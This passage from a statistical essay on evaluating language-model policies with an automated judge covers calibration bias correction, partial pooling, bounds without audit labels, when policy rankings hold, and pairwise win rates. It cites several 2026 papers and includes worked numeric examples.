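| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

Testing first works well when the bias is close to zero or very large, but poorly in between. A bigger problem is that the reported interval can be too narrow. With a bias of 0.03, the test passes about two thirds of the time. If the evaluator then reports the reuse interval, ±0.012, it will almost always exclude the true mean.

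An equivalence test can't show that reusing the calibration and ignoring the audit labels beats correcting it. The 90% interval for the bias would have to lie within plus or minus the break-even value, which is always less than one standard error of the mean residual. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side, so it is too wide however many labels the evaluator has. An audit can still show that the bias is too small to affect a decision.

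The last column of the table is an example of partial pooling, which adds only a fraction of the mean residual. If the biases of comparable policies average zero and have a standard deviation of τ, the best fraction is

(τ² + 0.006²) / (τ² + 0.006² + 0.020²)

For τ = 0.02 this is 0.52, and the typical error across such policies is about 0.014, compared with 0.020 for full correction. The evaluator needs labels from several earlier policies to estimate τ, and the next policy has to resemble them. If a policy has a bias of 0.10, partial pooling leaves almost half of it uncorrected. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) mentions Bayesian versions of prediction-powered inference, which also use prior information about the size of a predictor's errors.

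Wang, Abdeen and Ayer (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift*, combine testing, pooling and correction for clinical trials. For each source trial, they check whether adding its data makes predictions for held-out target patients noticeably worse. They pool the trials that pass, fit a model, and then use target patients alone to fit a correction. If no trial passes, they use only the target's data. The correction makes a wrongly accepted source less harmful than in plain test-then-pool, provided the difference between source and target is simple enough to learn from few patients.

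For a single policy with a random audit sample, full correction is the sensible default because its error doesn't depend on an unknown bias and its interval reflects the actual uncertainty. Partial pooling is worth the extra work when an evaluator regularly audits many similar policies.

### Bounds without target labels

Without target labels or a credible admissible set, the evaluator can only assume a limit. If the mean residual is between −Δ and +Δ, then

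calibrated mean − Δ ≤ true mean ≤ calibrated mean + Δ

If the calibrated mean is 0.72 and Δ = 0.05, the true mean is between 0.67 and 0.77. A standard error of 0.006 widens this range to about 0.66 to 0.78. Scoring more responses reduces only the extra width, which comes from sampling error.

Earlier audits can suggest a value for Δ. In the programming experiment, the calibration was off by 0.065 for an ordinary policy, so a limit of 0.02 for a similar judge would be hard to defend. But the error for a new kind of policy could be larger than any found in earlier audits.

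The evaluator can set different limits for different scores. Suppose 10% of target responses score above the highest labelled score, where f repeats its last value of 0.7. If she accepts a limit of 0.03 for the other 90% and assumes nothing about the 10%, the true average for the 10% could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The overall mean is then between 0.72 − 0.027 − 0.07 = 0.62 and 0.72 + 0.027 + 0.03 = 0.78. If she also assumes that the 10% are on average at least as good as f predicts, the lower bound rises to 0.69.

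She can also avoid choosing Δ by reporting how large the bias would have to be to change the decision. If a policy needs a mean of 0.70 for release and its calibrated mean is 0.72, the decision changes if the calibrated mean is more than 0.02 too high. Readers can then judge whether that much bias is plausible.

### When a ranking survives

Let M be a policy's calibrated mean and r its true mean residual. The difference between policies A and B is

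true mean of A − true mean of B = (M_A − M_B) + (r_A − r_B)

If A has the higher calibrated mean, it is actually better than B only if M_A − M_B is greater than r_B − r_A. Suppose the calibrated means are 0.74 for A and 0.70 for B. With residuals of −0.10 for A and −0.08 for B, the corrected means are 0.64 and 0.62, so A still ranks higher, although both calibrated means were much too high. With residuals of −0.05 and 0, the corrected means are 0.69 and 0.70, so B ranks higher.

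If the evaluator can assume only that each residual lies between −Δ and +Δ, the gap between the two policies has to exceed 2Δ to guarantee their ranking. With a limit of 0.05, the gap has to exceed 0.10. She may be able to defend a tighter limit on the difference between the residuals, for example if both policies are the same model with slightly different instructions.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend not reporting levels after a failed audit unless the evaluator recalibrates, but they still trust the ranking in their experiment. The ranking stayed correct because the policy that f overestimated was the one it ranked last. If f overestimates the policy it ranks first by the same amount, the ranking is probably wrong.

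The advice to report only a ranking is weak as a general rule. When one policy fails its audit and the others pass, the failure is evidence that the policies' mean residuals differ, and such differences can reverse a ranking. This happens with ordinary models, as in Fiedler's example of a judge that favoured the worse model. Reporting only a ranking makes sense if the audits show similar residuals for every policy, or if the gaps between the policies' estimates are larger than any plausible difference in their mean residuals.

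The advice is also too strict when audit labels are available. Landesberg and Narayan mention adding the mean residual but prefer to withhold the level, because the correction fixes only the mean. That is enough when the reported quantity is a mean outcome. An estimate from 50 random labels, with a standard error of 0.028, is more useful than no estimate.

Each policy needs its own residual correction. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* describes the error that arises when evaluators use outcome labels where they have them and uncorrected predictions elsewhere. Suppose the predictions are 0.1 too high for both policies, A and B, but half of A's responses have labels and only 5% of B's do. A's estimated mean is then 0.05 too high and B's is 0.095 too high, so B gains 0.045 over A only because fewer of its responses have labels. The separate corrections remove this error.

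Correcting each policy's estimate separately makes comparisons noisier. With 100 labels for each policy and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, the corrected difference has a standard error of 0.028, so its 95% interval is about ±0.055. Labelling both policies' responses to the same prompts can reduce this error. If the paired residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.020.

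### Pairwise win rates

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, proposes giving up levels from the start and estimating how often one policy beats another on the same prompt, with ties counting as half. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's. A calibration function m then converts this difference D into the probability that A's response is really better, and its average over the prompts estimates the win rate:

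win rate of A over B = E[m(D)]

If the judge becomes more lenient and adds the same amount to every score, the differences don't change, so neither does the estimate. The method doesn't help if the judge favours one policy's style, because the relation between D and the outcome then changes. As Sood acknowledges, m has to transport just as f does.

Sood reanalysed a public sample from Landesberg and Narayan's Chatbot Arena experiment. Among 480 labelled responses from the source policy, 61% had a score of exactly 0.85, and the correlation between scores and outcomes was only 0.39. When Sood paired these responses with each other, the response with the higher score had the better outcome in 73.6% of the pairs with different scores. But most of these pairs contain answers to different prompts, whereas a win rate compares answers to the same prompt.

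There were only 49 labelled pairs on the same prompt. The judge gave equal scores in 46.9% of them and was right in 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing responses than at measuring them. The breakdown by policy doesn't support this for ordinary policies:

| Policy compared with the source | Pairs | Pairs with different scores | Judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
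| Rerun | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| New system prompt | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Unhelpful | 20 | 18 | 18 |

Excluding the deliberately unhelpful policy, the judge was right in four of eight pairs. Eight pairs are too few to show that it was guessing, but they give no reason to trust it on close comparisons.

A win rate also measures something different from a mean outcome. If policy A's outcomes are 0.05 higher than policy B's on 60% of prompts and 0.20 lower on the rest, A wins most comparisons but its mean outcome is 0.05 lower. An evaluator who cares about rare, serious failures should therefore not choose a policy by its win rate.

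Asking a judge to compare two responses directly can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, checked judges on a collection of summaries and found that cycles were rare overall, at 0.8% to 4.1%, but that 33% to 67% of documents had at least one. Subtracting two scores can't produce a cycle on a single prompt, since numbers always have an order. With either method, the evaluator can label a random sample of pairs and add the mean residual to the estimated win rate, which makes it unbiased whether or not m transports.
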